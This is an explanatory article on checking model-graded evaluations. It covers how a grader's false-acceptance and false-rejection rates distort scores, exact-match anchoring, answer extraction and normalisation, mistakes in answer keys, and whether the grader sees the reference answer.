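# Checking model-graded evaluations with exact-match scoring and a second grader

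## What a model-graded score measures

In a model-graded evaluation, one language model answers questions and another marks the answers. The second model is called the grader or, in many papers, the "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It usually marks each answer correct or incorrect, and the score people quote is the share of answers it marked correct. Graders make mistakes that rarely cancel out, so this share usually differs from the tested model's accuracy, although most readers treat the two as the same. One way to measure the mistakes is to run the grader on questions with known answers and compare its marks with those of a fixed scoring rule. Another is to have a different grader mark the same answers and study where the two disagree.

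### Why evaluations use graders

A few lines of code can score a multiple-choice test by comparing the letter the model picked with the letter in the answer key. Free-form answers are harder to score, even when they are short. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's national college entrance exam, and rewrote the multiple-choice problems as short-answer ones so that no model could score by guessing. Different runs can write the same answer in different ways, such as "35" and "the answer is 35", or a half as a fraction and as 0.5. Comparing character strings would miss these matches, and marking every run by hand was impractical, so the researchers had GPT-5 decide whether each final answer was equivalent to the official one.

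Longer responses often have no fixed answer for a rule to match. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for high-stakes professional reasoning, experts wrote rubrics, and a grader decides whether each response meets each criterion. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave models plain-language observations from unfamiliar physical worlds, such as one where force is proportional to velocity, and asked for the underlying laws. Checking whether the proposed laws explain every observation requires understanding what they mean. A person could do this, but Zhang had hundreds of outputs to mark.

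### Gold labels, exact match and the two kinds of error

A gold label is the answer, or the correct/incorrect mark, that a benchmark's makers treat as true. The grading prompt in *TruthRL* (2025) begins by instructing the grader to take the ground truth as always correct, so a grader that follows it will reproduce any mistake in the answer key. Error rates vary between answer keys, so each key has to be checked. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) built 791,060 factual questions from Arabic Wikipedia for *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They checked 1,500 of the gold answers against the source text and found none that it contradicted. Gold labels are less certain for professional work. The two experts who marked responses for *PRBench* agreed with each other about as well as most of the graders agreed with them.

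In exact-match scoring, a program extracts the final answer, normalises it (by removing stray punctuation or differences of case, for instance) and marks it correct if it equals the gold answer. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but its accuracy depends on which wordings the program accepts. Aijaz and colleagues used a looser rule that looks for the gold answer anywhere in the response. In a pilot with gold answers in Arabic only, a model asked in English got credit for 6 of 200 facts. After the researchers added alternative names, the count rose to 30. They later had two graders re-mark at least 1,000 answers from each set of results and found that the rule was wrong on between 4.6% and 13.4% of answers, mostly because it had rejected answers that the graders thought correct.

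A grader can go wrong in two directions. False acceptance is marking a wrong answer correct, and false rejection is marking a correct answer wrong. Two rates describe how often a grader avoids these errors:

- Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The false rejection rate is 1 − q1.
- Specificity, written q0, is the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects. The false acceptance rate is 1 − q0.

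They need separate names because a grader can do very well on one and poorly on the other. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models judged feedback on faulty student-style programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Someone who checked only how they handled valid feedback would greatly overrate them.

### From error rates to a score

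Let θ be the tested model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that really are correct, and let p be the graded score, the share that the grader accepts. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total, and the grader accepts a fraction q1 of them, which contributes θ·q1 to the score. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − θ. The grader rejects a fraction q0 of those and lets through 1 − q0, which contributes (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The graded score is the sum:

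p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Only the first term comes from correct answers. The second comes from wrong answers that the grader marks correct, and it is largest when the tested model is weak, because a weak model gives more wrong answers.

A grader with fixed error rates can overstate one model's accuracy and understate another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works through a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (q1 = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (q0 = 0.7). Suppose a weak model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct. The grader accepts 180 of the correct answers and 240 of the 800 wrong ones. The score is 0.42, more than twice the true accuracy, and over half of the accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose a strong model gets 950 of 1,000 right. The grader accepts 855 of those and 15 of the 50 wrong answers, for a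 score of 0.87, which is below the true accuracy of 0.95.

| True accuracy θ | From correct answers, θ·q1 | From wrong answers, (1 − θ)(1 − q0) | Graded score p | Score minus truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.87 | −0.08 |

When θ = 0.75, the score equals the true accuracy because the grader's two kinds of error cancel. It marks 7.5% of all answers wrong when they are correct, and another 7.5% correct when they are wrong, so 15% of its marks are mistakes. In general, the errors cancel when θ(1 − q1) = (1 − θ)(1 − q0), which gives θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). The score is too high when θ is below this value and too low when θ is above it.

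Rearranging the formula shows another effect:

p = (1 − q0) + θ(q1 + q0 − 1)

As true accuracy rises from 0 to 1, the score rises only from 1 − q0 to q1, here from 0.3 to 0.9. The slope, q1 + q0 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. With a slope of 0.6, a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as a gap of 6. The graders in *Beyond Consensus* would do much worse. With q1 at about 0.96 and q0 at about 0.25, the slope is about 0.21, so two models with true accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 would score about 0.79 and 0.92, and both would look good.

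A longer test does not help, because more questions only reduce the score's random scatter around p, which is not the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated this with the same grader, running 10,000 tests of 1,000 answers each at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the raw score should contain the true accuracy in about 95% of tests, but it almost never did except at a few levels.

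The formula is exact when q1 and q0 are the grader's rates on the same answers that produced the score. If the rates come from elsewhere, using the formula assumes that they also apply to these answers. The table above makes this assumption by giving a weak model and a strong model the same q1 and q0. But a strong model's wrong answers may well be more plausible, and so harder for the grader to reject.

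### Two ways to check a grader

Anyone who knew q1 and q0 could solve the formula for θ and correct the score. But nobody knows these values in advance, and many evaluators do not try to find them. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's output as the truth or apply rough remedies, such as combining the results of several prompts, without modelling the grader's errors.

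*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) measured those errors by comparing graders and exact match with human marks on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, a task simple enough that people hardly disagreed. Even the best graders gave scores up to 5 points away from the human ones, and most graders tended to accept doubtful answers. Exact match agreed with the human marks less often than the graders did, and it typically errs by rejecting correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

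Exact-match anchoring compares the grader with a scoring rule on an anchor set, a collection of answers to questions whose gold labels a program can check. The grader and the rule both mark each answer, and counting the four combinations of marks gives estimates of q1 and q0, provided that the rule is reliable. Park and colleagues could do this for the 227 of their 339 problems that have whole-number answers. Their program extracted a final answer from 70,431 of the 95,072 runs on those problems, about 74%, and on these it gave the same mark as GPT-5 99.31% of the time. That is strong evidence that GPT-5 marks whole-number answers reliably, and far better than anything in the 2024 comparison. The evidence is indirect for the other 112 problems, whose answers are mostly fractions and symbolic expressions, and those are the problems for which the researchers needed a grader.

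In dual-judge validation, a second grader marks the same answers as the first, and the evaluator studies the cases where their marks differ. The method doesn't need answers that a program can check, so it works on open-ended tasks where exact match cannot. If two graders apply the same criteria to an answer and give opposite marks, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Both may also be wrong when they agree. Zhang had a Claude model and a GPT model mark every output separately, using the same prompt and criteria, fixed beforehand. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs for any of the physical worlds, a person reviewed every disputed case, and that person's verdict replaced the models' verdicts.

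### Two names that papers use loosely

Zhang's "dual LLM judges" are two models applying one rule, whereas Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use "dual-judge" to mean two rules applied to one answer. They showed partly covered British traffic signs to four AI systems and collected 4,680 descriptions of what the signs meant. Each description got a quality score from 0 to 10 and, separately, a strict yes or no on whether it was equivalent to a human-written reference. 373 descriptions (8.0%) scored above 7 but failed the equivalence test, while only 28 passed it with a score below 5.

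The 8.0% is not an error rate, because a description can read well and still leave out something in the reference, in which case both marks are right. Noe and colleagues point out that their two judges must disagree by construction. Zhang's disagreements, however, are evidence of mistakes because both models were given the same question. To interpret a "dual-judge disagreement rate", a reader therefore first needs to know whether the judges differ in the model used or the question asked. Sometimes they differ in neither. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a metric from RAGAS, an evaluation software library, in which the "two judges" are two prompts that present the question, the answer and the reference in different orders. The metric averages the two scores, which evens out the effect of the order but hides the disagreements that a validation needs.

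"Exact match" can also mean agreement between two verdicts on the same answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define it as the proportion of items on which a grader's verdict matches the human label. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue models, uses the abbreviation EM for the percentage of cases in which two markers assign the same binary score. Raw agreement is a clearer name, because this measure compares two marks, while exact-match scoring compares an answer with a gold answer. Raw agreement includes matches that would occur by chance, so Norman and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts them. "85% exact match" may therefore mean that a model got 85% of the questions right under a fixed rule, or that a grader and a person gave the same verdict 85% of the time, which can happen even when the model got nearly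 every question wrong.

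## Choosing questions with known answers and scoring them by rule

Exact-match anchoring treats the scoring rule's mark as the truth, so every mistake by the rule counts as a mistake by the grader. Suppose a perfect grader marks 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and the rule wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. The rule then rejects the 200 wrong answers and 80 correct ones. The grader accepts those 80, so its specificity appears to be 200/280, or 71%, instead of 100%. The distortion grows as the tested model improves. If 950 of the answers are correct, the same rule rejects 50 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, and the perfect grader's specificity appears to be about 34%. An anchor set therefore needs questions that a rule can mark more reliably than the grader does, and evaluators should check this before relying on the rule.

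### Which answers a rule can mark

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well programs and language models judge whether an answer matches a reference answer. They took questions from 41 sources, collected answers from 22 models, and had at least two people label each answer they kept. The benchmark has 250 questions for each of four answer types. Every question has one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing would score 50%. Math-Verify, a widely used library of rules for comparing mathematical answers, scored 66.95%.

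Because half of the answers are correct, accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one:

| Answer type | Math-Verify, accuracy | Math-Verify, Youden's J | GPT-4o, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 85.6% | 0.71 | 94.8% |
| Algebraic expressions | 75.6% | 0.51 | 90.2% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 0.10 | 96.8% |
| Short text | 51.6% | 0.03 | 90.8% |
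| All | 66.95% | 0.34 | 93.15% |

GPT-4o was more accurate than Math-Verify even on numeric answers, so using Math-Verify unchanged to check GPT-4o on these questions would mean checking it against a less accurate grader.

The low multiple-choice figure probably comes from scoring option letters with a mathematics library, since a rule written for letters can match them easily. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule for each kind of task on answers from 36 models and compared the results with a larger model's labels, which agreed with people on 97.5% of a checked sample. Matching letters gave the right mark for 88% to 93% of answers on five of six multiple-choice tests. The mathematics rule was right 94.4% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers, but only 73.3% on MATH, where many answers are expressions.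 The rule for phrases taken from a passage was right 67% to 77% of the time. Letters and whole numbers are the safest choices for an anchor set, and short names can work if the answer key lists the accepted alternatives.

Code is different because the rule runs the program on test inputs and checks the outputs, so the program's wording doesn't matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Judged against the original tests, a careful grader that rejected those faulty programs would seem to be rejecting correct ones. Extended tests can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, only about half of the programs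 that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were really wrong.

### Extracting and normalising the answer

Models usually write reasoning before they answer, so a program first has to find the final answer. Evaluators commonly ask the model to end with a fixed phrase, such as "Final answer:", and search for it with a regular expression (a text-matching pattern). If the phrase is missing, the program can try looser patterns. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), the program looked first for an explicit declaration, then for wordings such as "the correct answer is A", and finally for the last capital letter standing alone. Each fallback extracts answers from more responses but is more likely to extract the wrong text. The last isolated letter could be an option the model had just ruled out, or the pronoun "I".

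In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that changing the extraction rule changed the scores of eight of ten models. The median change was 1.3 points and the largest was 79.7. Sometimes the answer is lost before extraction. One benchmark stopped each response at the first line break. One model produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so its outputs were empty. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before extraction raised its score by 85.9 points. A check on one model could easily miss such a failure, so it is worth reading some raw responses from every model.

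Normalisation then removes differences that should not affect the mark. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested this step without human labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, then giving each original and its rewrite to a rule. Every rejection is an error because the two versions are equivalent by construction. The share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across four rule configurations. Two settings of Math-Verify gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. With the library's default setting, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer.

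These percentages are not error rates on real responses, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others. But the test needs no graphics processors or human labels, so anyone building an anchor set can run it on their own answer key. Xin also recommends reporting the rule's name, version and settings, which papers seldom include.

### Answers that no rule can read

Some responses contain no answer that the program can extract. Evaluators treat them in different ways, and the choice changes the score. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to ten-option questions, the program reads 900 of them, and 720 of those are correct:

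| Treatment of the 100 unreadable answers | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as wrong | 72% |
| Pick a random option for each | about 73% |
| Leave them out | 80% |

All three treatments are in use. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) counts unreadable answers as wrong, and *ABCD* (2026) replaces them with a random option. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out responses with no extractable answer or confidence statement, an average of 17% of responses. *ScopeBench* (2026) keeps unreadable responses in the total but does not count them as errors. In the example, this would give an error rate of 18% even though only 72% of the answers are known to be correct. This choice makes little difference in *ScopeBench*, where 17 of the 21 models had no unreadable responses.

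Unreadable answers are not a random sample, so leaving them out can bias the scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the extractor failed on over 60% of Llama-3 70B's answers to open-form mathematics questions, and on around 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 29 points and contributed to its fall of 13 places in a ranking of 36 models. In the study of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test written by subject experts, coverage (the share of responses that the program could read) ranged from 50% to 100% across 36 models. Safety filters and failed requests were among the causes of low coverage. The main analysis kept only the 29 models with coverage of at least 95%.

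The answers that a scoring rule fails to extract can also be more or less accurate than the rest. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about the language features that children learn when they start to read. When regular expressions failed to extract a multiple-choice answer, a language model tried to identify the chosen letter. On the English test, this recovered 34 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, all correct, and 40 from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 15 of them correct. Leaving these answers out would have lowered Claude's score from 94.2% to 92.2% and raised Qwen's from 48.9% to 53.6%. Counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude's score to 69.3%.

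A change in coverage can make a model look more accurate. *CAVEWOMAN* compared models' normal answers with compressed ones, and some models seemed to become more accurate when they wrote less, partly because the program could read short answers more often. For one small model, the readable share on science and mathematics questions rose by 38.7 percentage points from 49.2%. The study therefore does not report a gain when the program could read less than 95% of the normal answers.

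A report should give coverage for each model and answer type, and say how it treated the unreadable answers. It can also give the range of possible scores, which in the example runs from 72% if all the unreadable answers are wrong to 82% if they are all correct. For an anchor set, the grader's measured error rates apply only to the answers the rule could read. The agreement that Park and colleagues found between GPT-5 and their rule, for instance, does not cover the 26% of runs that their program could not read. A language model can recover some of the missing answers, as Lelièvre and colleagues' did, but the evaluator should keep its marks separate from the rule's, because combining them would partly check one grader against another.

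### Correct answers that rules reject

Even after extraction and normalisation, rules for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and generated two responses per question, giving 8,000 examples. GPT-4o labelled every response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked its labels on 1,000 examples, including some from a general-science dataset, and agreed closely with them (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

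The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the responses from one strong model. They report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. Precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets and at least 0.98 on general science. Recall was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
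| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

VERL mainly compares strings, while the other two can also interpret mathematical notation. In one case, the rules rejected the answer 45° where the reference was π/4.

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, differs from specificity, the share of wrong answers that the rule rejects. If 80% of the answers are correct and the rule's recall is 0.9, a precision of 0.99 means that the rule accepts about 3.6% of the wrong answers. This figure would change with the share of correct answers, so precision measured on one model's responses does not carry over to another's. Recall also varied between models and was lower for the stronger ones, apparently because they solve harder questions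 whose answers are more difficult to compare by rule.

Huang and colleagues also had small language models grade the answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. The general-purpose model with the highest recall, which had 7 billion parameters, accepted 59% of the correct answers in this group, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. On Skywork-OR1, adding this model to the rule raised recall from 0.88 to 0.92 and lowered precision from 0.988 to 0.976. This may be a good trade for some uses, but the combination is no longer a fixed rule.

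Recall can be much worse on questions whose answers are hard to check by rule. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on 750 responses to mathematics problems that others had selected as hard to verify. The checkers accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers, and none accepted more than 1.6% of the wrong ones.

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure for a broad range of subjects. A rule based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted, while a small language model that the team had trained as a checker accepted 78.7%. The rule rejected, for example, "4.9 N·m" where the reference was "4.9 J", and a line in space written without "x =", "y =" and "z =".

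Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers that the rule correctly rejected, so 22.2% is not necessarily the rule's recall. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 0.47 for the Hugging Face checker on general-science questions from a dataset that Ma and colleagues built, though with different responses and labels. The comparison also favours the trained checker, which learned from Gemini's verdicts. Since the sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

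One audit in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis re-examined 226,000 responses that rules had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. In a separate study using MATH-500, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rules can therefore mark answers more accurately than language models, but only when they cover the forms a correct answer can take.

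### Mistakes in the answer key

A rule that compares answers perfectly will still give wrong marks if the key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 exact-match physics questions from HLE and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Some other keys were incomplete. A question about metal fatigue, for example, required a maximum number of load cycles. The key used 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, so a model that used 10⁶ got no credit.

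Anchoring can hide mistakes in the answer key, because a grader that follows a wrong key will agree with the exact-match rule. If the grader works out the right answer itself, its correct mark will be counted as a mistake.

A simple audit is to draw questions at random, have experts solve them before seeing the answer key, and investigate every difference. Because the sample is random, its error rate estimates that of the whole set. If the experts find no errors in n questions, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. That limit is 3% for 100 questions and 0.2% for the 1,500 gold answers that Aijaz and colleagues checked without finding a contradiction.

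Expert time is expensive, so many audits look only at questions that models appear to get wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks and decide whether each apparent failure came from the model, the grader or the benchmark. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, only 4 of 152 audited failures were the model's fault. On two of these, most of the failures were errors by rule-based graders, one of which gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the reference answer was the equivalent √6P/18. For the physics questions in HLE, correcting the evaluation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the corrected test kept only 116 of the original 202 questions.

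For these four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This is an efficient way to find correct answers marked wrong, but it cannot find wrong answers marked correct, so the corrections tend to raise scores. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language AI, describes a similar limit. Its audit covers questions that at least one strong model got wrong, so it misses defects in questions that every model "answered correctly". Auditing a random sample of accepted answers as well would help find the errors these reviews miss.

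When many models give the same "wrong" answer, that also suggests the key may be wrong or incomplete, because models that are guessing should give different answers. During development, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. A native Kiswahili speaker who later reviewed the questions mostly added other valid answers that the key had missed.

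When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the question needs checking, because the key may be wrong or the models may share a misconception. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which at least half of the models gave the same non-gold answer. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these, confirmed a labelling error in 238 (23.8%), and judged 653 to be false alarms. A statistical ranking based on more models can do better. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used responses from 114 models to estimate how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. Of the 200 questions it ranked most suspicious, 95% had label errors. Neither method can find a question that all the models misread in the same way as its author, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) acknowledges this problem.

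When an audit finds a mistake, the evaluator can correct the key, add a missing answer or remove the question. The evaluator should apply the change to every model's answers, including those that matched the old key.

### Strict or lenient rules

The advantage of strict normalisation is that an answer it accepts is almost certainly correct. Lenient rules can lose this advantage in ways that an average does not show. One rule Xin tested allowed numbers to differ from the reference by up to 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Questions with whole-number answers need no tolerance.

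Measured quantities need some tolerance, but no setting eliminates both false acceptances and false rejections. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audited an automatic checker on 200 scientific outputs. The checker accepted two altered circuit values because they were within its tolerance, and rejected six correct shapes because they were built from different meshes. Loosening the numerical tolerance would not have stopped it from rejecting the shapes and might have let through more wrong values.

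The argument for lenient scoring is that most benchmarks are meant to measure knowledge or reasoning, not formatting. Berriche and colleagues reviewed the aims of their eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to test whether a model follows an output format. In such tests, rejecting a correct answer for a stray full stop only adds error. But wording matters when the question asks for a particular term. For short answers, Lelièvre and colleagues instructed their graders to ignore capitalisation, hyphens and spacing but to reject synonyms unless the answer key listed them. Listing the alternatives in the key also lets anyone inspect them.

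For an anchor set, it usually makes sense to be lenient about spacing, punctuation and the text around an answer, and strict about its value. An evaluator who is unsure can run a strict rule and a lenient one on the same answers and have a person check the ones the rules score differently. If there are too many to check, the model's accuracy on the readable answers lies between the two scores, as long as the strict rule accepts no wrong answers and the lenient one rejects no correct ones.

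## Deciding whether the grader sees the correct answer

Before running the grader on the anchor answers that a rule has already marked, the evaluator must decide whether to include the gold answer in the grader's prompt. A grader that sees the gold answer only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing, while one that doesn't has to judge whether the answer is correct, which may require solving the question. An error rate measured with the gold answer in the prompt usually greatly understates the error rate without it.

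### Matching an answer and judging it

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call grading with a reference answer "answer matching". They compared it with grading without one, using one model's responses to the hardest questions in MATH. They took Math-Verify's marks as the truth and measured each grader's agreement with those marks using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when its prompt included the reference answer and 0.72 when it did not. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer, far higher than DeepSeek-V3 scored without it, although DeepSeek-V3 is about 400 times larger.

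Checking a response directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference answer. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, a grader can look for a cycle. Comparing the response with a reference graph is harder and would reject most correct answers.

Many published figures for grader accuracy measure how well a model matches answers to a reference answer. GPT-5 had the official answers when Park and colleagues compared its marks with those from their program, and the graders in *VerifyBench* also had a reference answer. Neither result shows how well the same models would mark those answers without one.

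### How solving ability limits the grader

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) model a grader that has no reference answer. It solves the question itself and accepts only responses that match its answer. Let c be the probability that the grader's answer is right, and k the number of possible answers.

- The grader accepts a correct response when its own answer is right, so q1 = c.
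- It accepts a wrong response when it has made the same mistake. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, this happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), so q0 = 1 − (1 − c)/(k − 1).

Youden's J is then (ck − 1)/(k − 1). It is zero when c = 1/k, which is the accuracy of a guess.

A grader that solves 70% of four-option questions and doesn't see the gold answers has a sensitivity of 0.7, a specificity of 0.9 and a J of 0.6. If the tested model gets 80% of the questions right, the graded score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the evaluator had measured the grader with the gold answers in its prompt and found 0.98 for both rates, solving the score formula with those rates would give a corrected accuracy of (0.58 − 0.02)/0.96, or about 58%, which recovers almost none of the missing 22 points.

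The grader catches fewer wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes as the tested model. If the grader always picks the tested model's wrong option when it gets a question wrong itself, its specificity drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and J from 0.6 to 0.4. This is a real risk when the two models were trained on similar data.

Chen and colleagues tested the model with Claude Sonnet as the grader. They report AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Sonnet itself solved 26.7% of the five-option research mathematics questions and graded them with an AUC of 0.49. It solved 56.7% of the factual questions and graded them with an AUC of 0.74. Four graders from other model families showed the same pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 on the mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on the factual questions.

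The 0.74 comes from comparing correct and wrong answers to the same question. Pooling all the questions raises it to 0.86, because a grader can then beat chance without reading the answers, by accepting answers to questions that look easy and rejecting answers to questions that look hard. Pooled error rates on an anchor set can make a grader look better than it is for the same reason.

The model covers questions with one right answer and a grader that has no rubric or outside evidence. It underestimates graders when a simple check is enough. For example, a grader can notice a wrong unit or a faulty step in a proof without being able to solve the problem.

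### What a correct reference adds

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this limit against human marks. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, mostly on business and finance, and three analysts marked each response. After dropping the 13% on which the analysts reached no verdict, they had five of the models grade the rest with no reference, with a reference the grader had written itself, and with a human-written one. They also split the results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly when it took the test. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human marks for three of the graders:

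| Grader | Questions | No reference | Grader's own | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| | Answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | Answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | All | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| | Answered correctly | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | Answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
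| | Answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | Answered wrongly | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o's kappa was 0.48 overall but only 0.21 on the questions it could not answer. On those questions, giving it a reference answer it had written itself hardly helped, while a human-written reference raised its kappa to 0.67. With a human-written reference, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, graded better than GPT-4o did with a self-written one. Current graders would solve many more of the questions than these 2024 models, but evaluators mostly want to test new models on questions that are still hard.

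The reference must be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked about as well as human-written references (kappa 0.61 and 0.69, a difference that was not statistically significant). Deliberately wrong references gave a kappa of 0.21, well below the 0.46 with no reference, mainly because graders then rejected correct answers. In practice, 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that Krumdick and colleagues took from MT-Bench, a popular set of test conversations, were wrong or inconsistent.

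### When the grader's own knowledge conflicts with the reference

Including a reference in the prompt doesn't stop a grader from using what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) with questions from four factual datasets. For each question, they replaced the reference with a false one and wrote two responses, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A grader that follows its instructions should accept whichever response matches the reference in its prompt. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, and the researchers kept only those that all 13 graders considered wrong.

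With the original references, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5% of the time on SciQ, a set of science questions. With random replacements, it was right only 49.8% of the time and accepted only 14.0% of the responses that matched the false reference. Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode accepted 92.7% of the matching responses, but it also accepted about three quarters of those that agreed with the original reference and contradicted the supplied one. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so newer graders may largely avoid the problem.

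The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. None removed the drop in accuracy, shown here in percentage points for SciQ:

| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the supplied reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Given examples with replaced references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

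Step-by-step reasoning made the grader more accurate when the reference answer was replaced with a plausible one, but less accurate when the replacement was random. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the grader had used outside knowledge in all of them. In one, the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The grader wrote that the response matched the reference, but rejected it because the answer should be Shere Khan.

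Graders can also defer too much to a reference solution. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), graders marked students' work with no solution, with a correct one and with a deliberately false one. Every grader was less accurate with the false solution than with none, and many correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from it. The two results are consistent if graders follow a reference when they are unsure of their own answer and override it when they are confident. In line with this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues found smaller drops for facts that change quickly, and almost none when the replacement was the answer the grader would have given.

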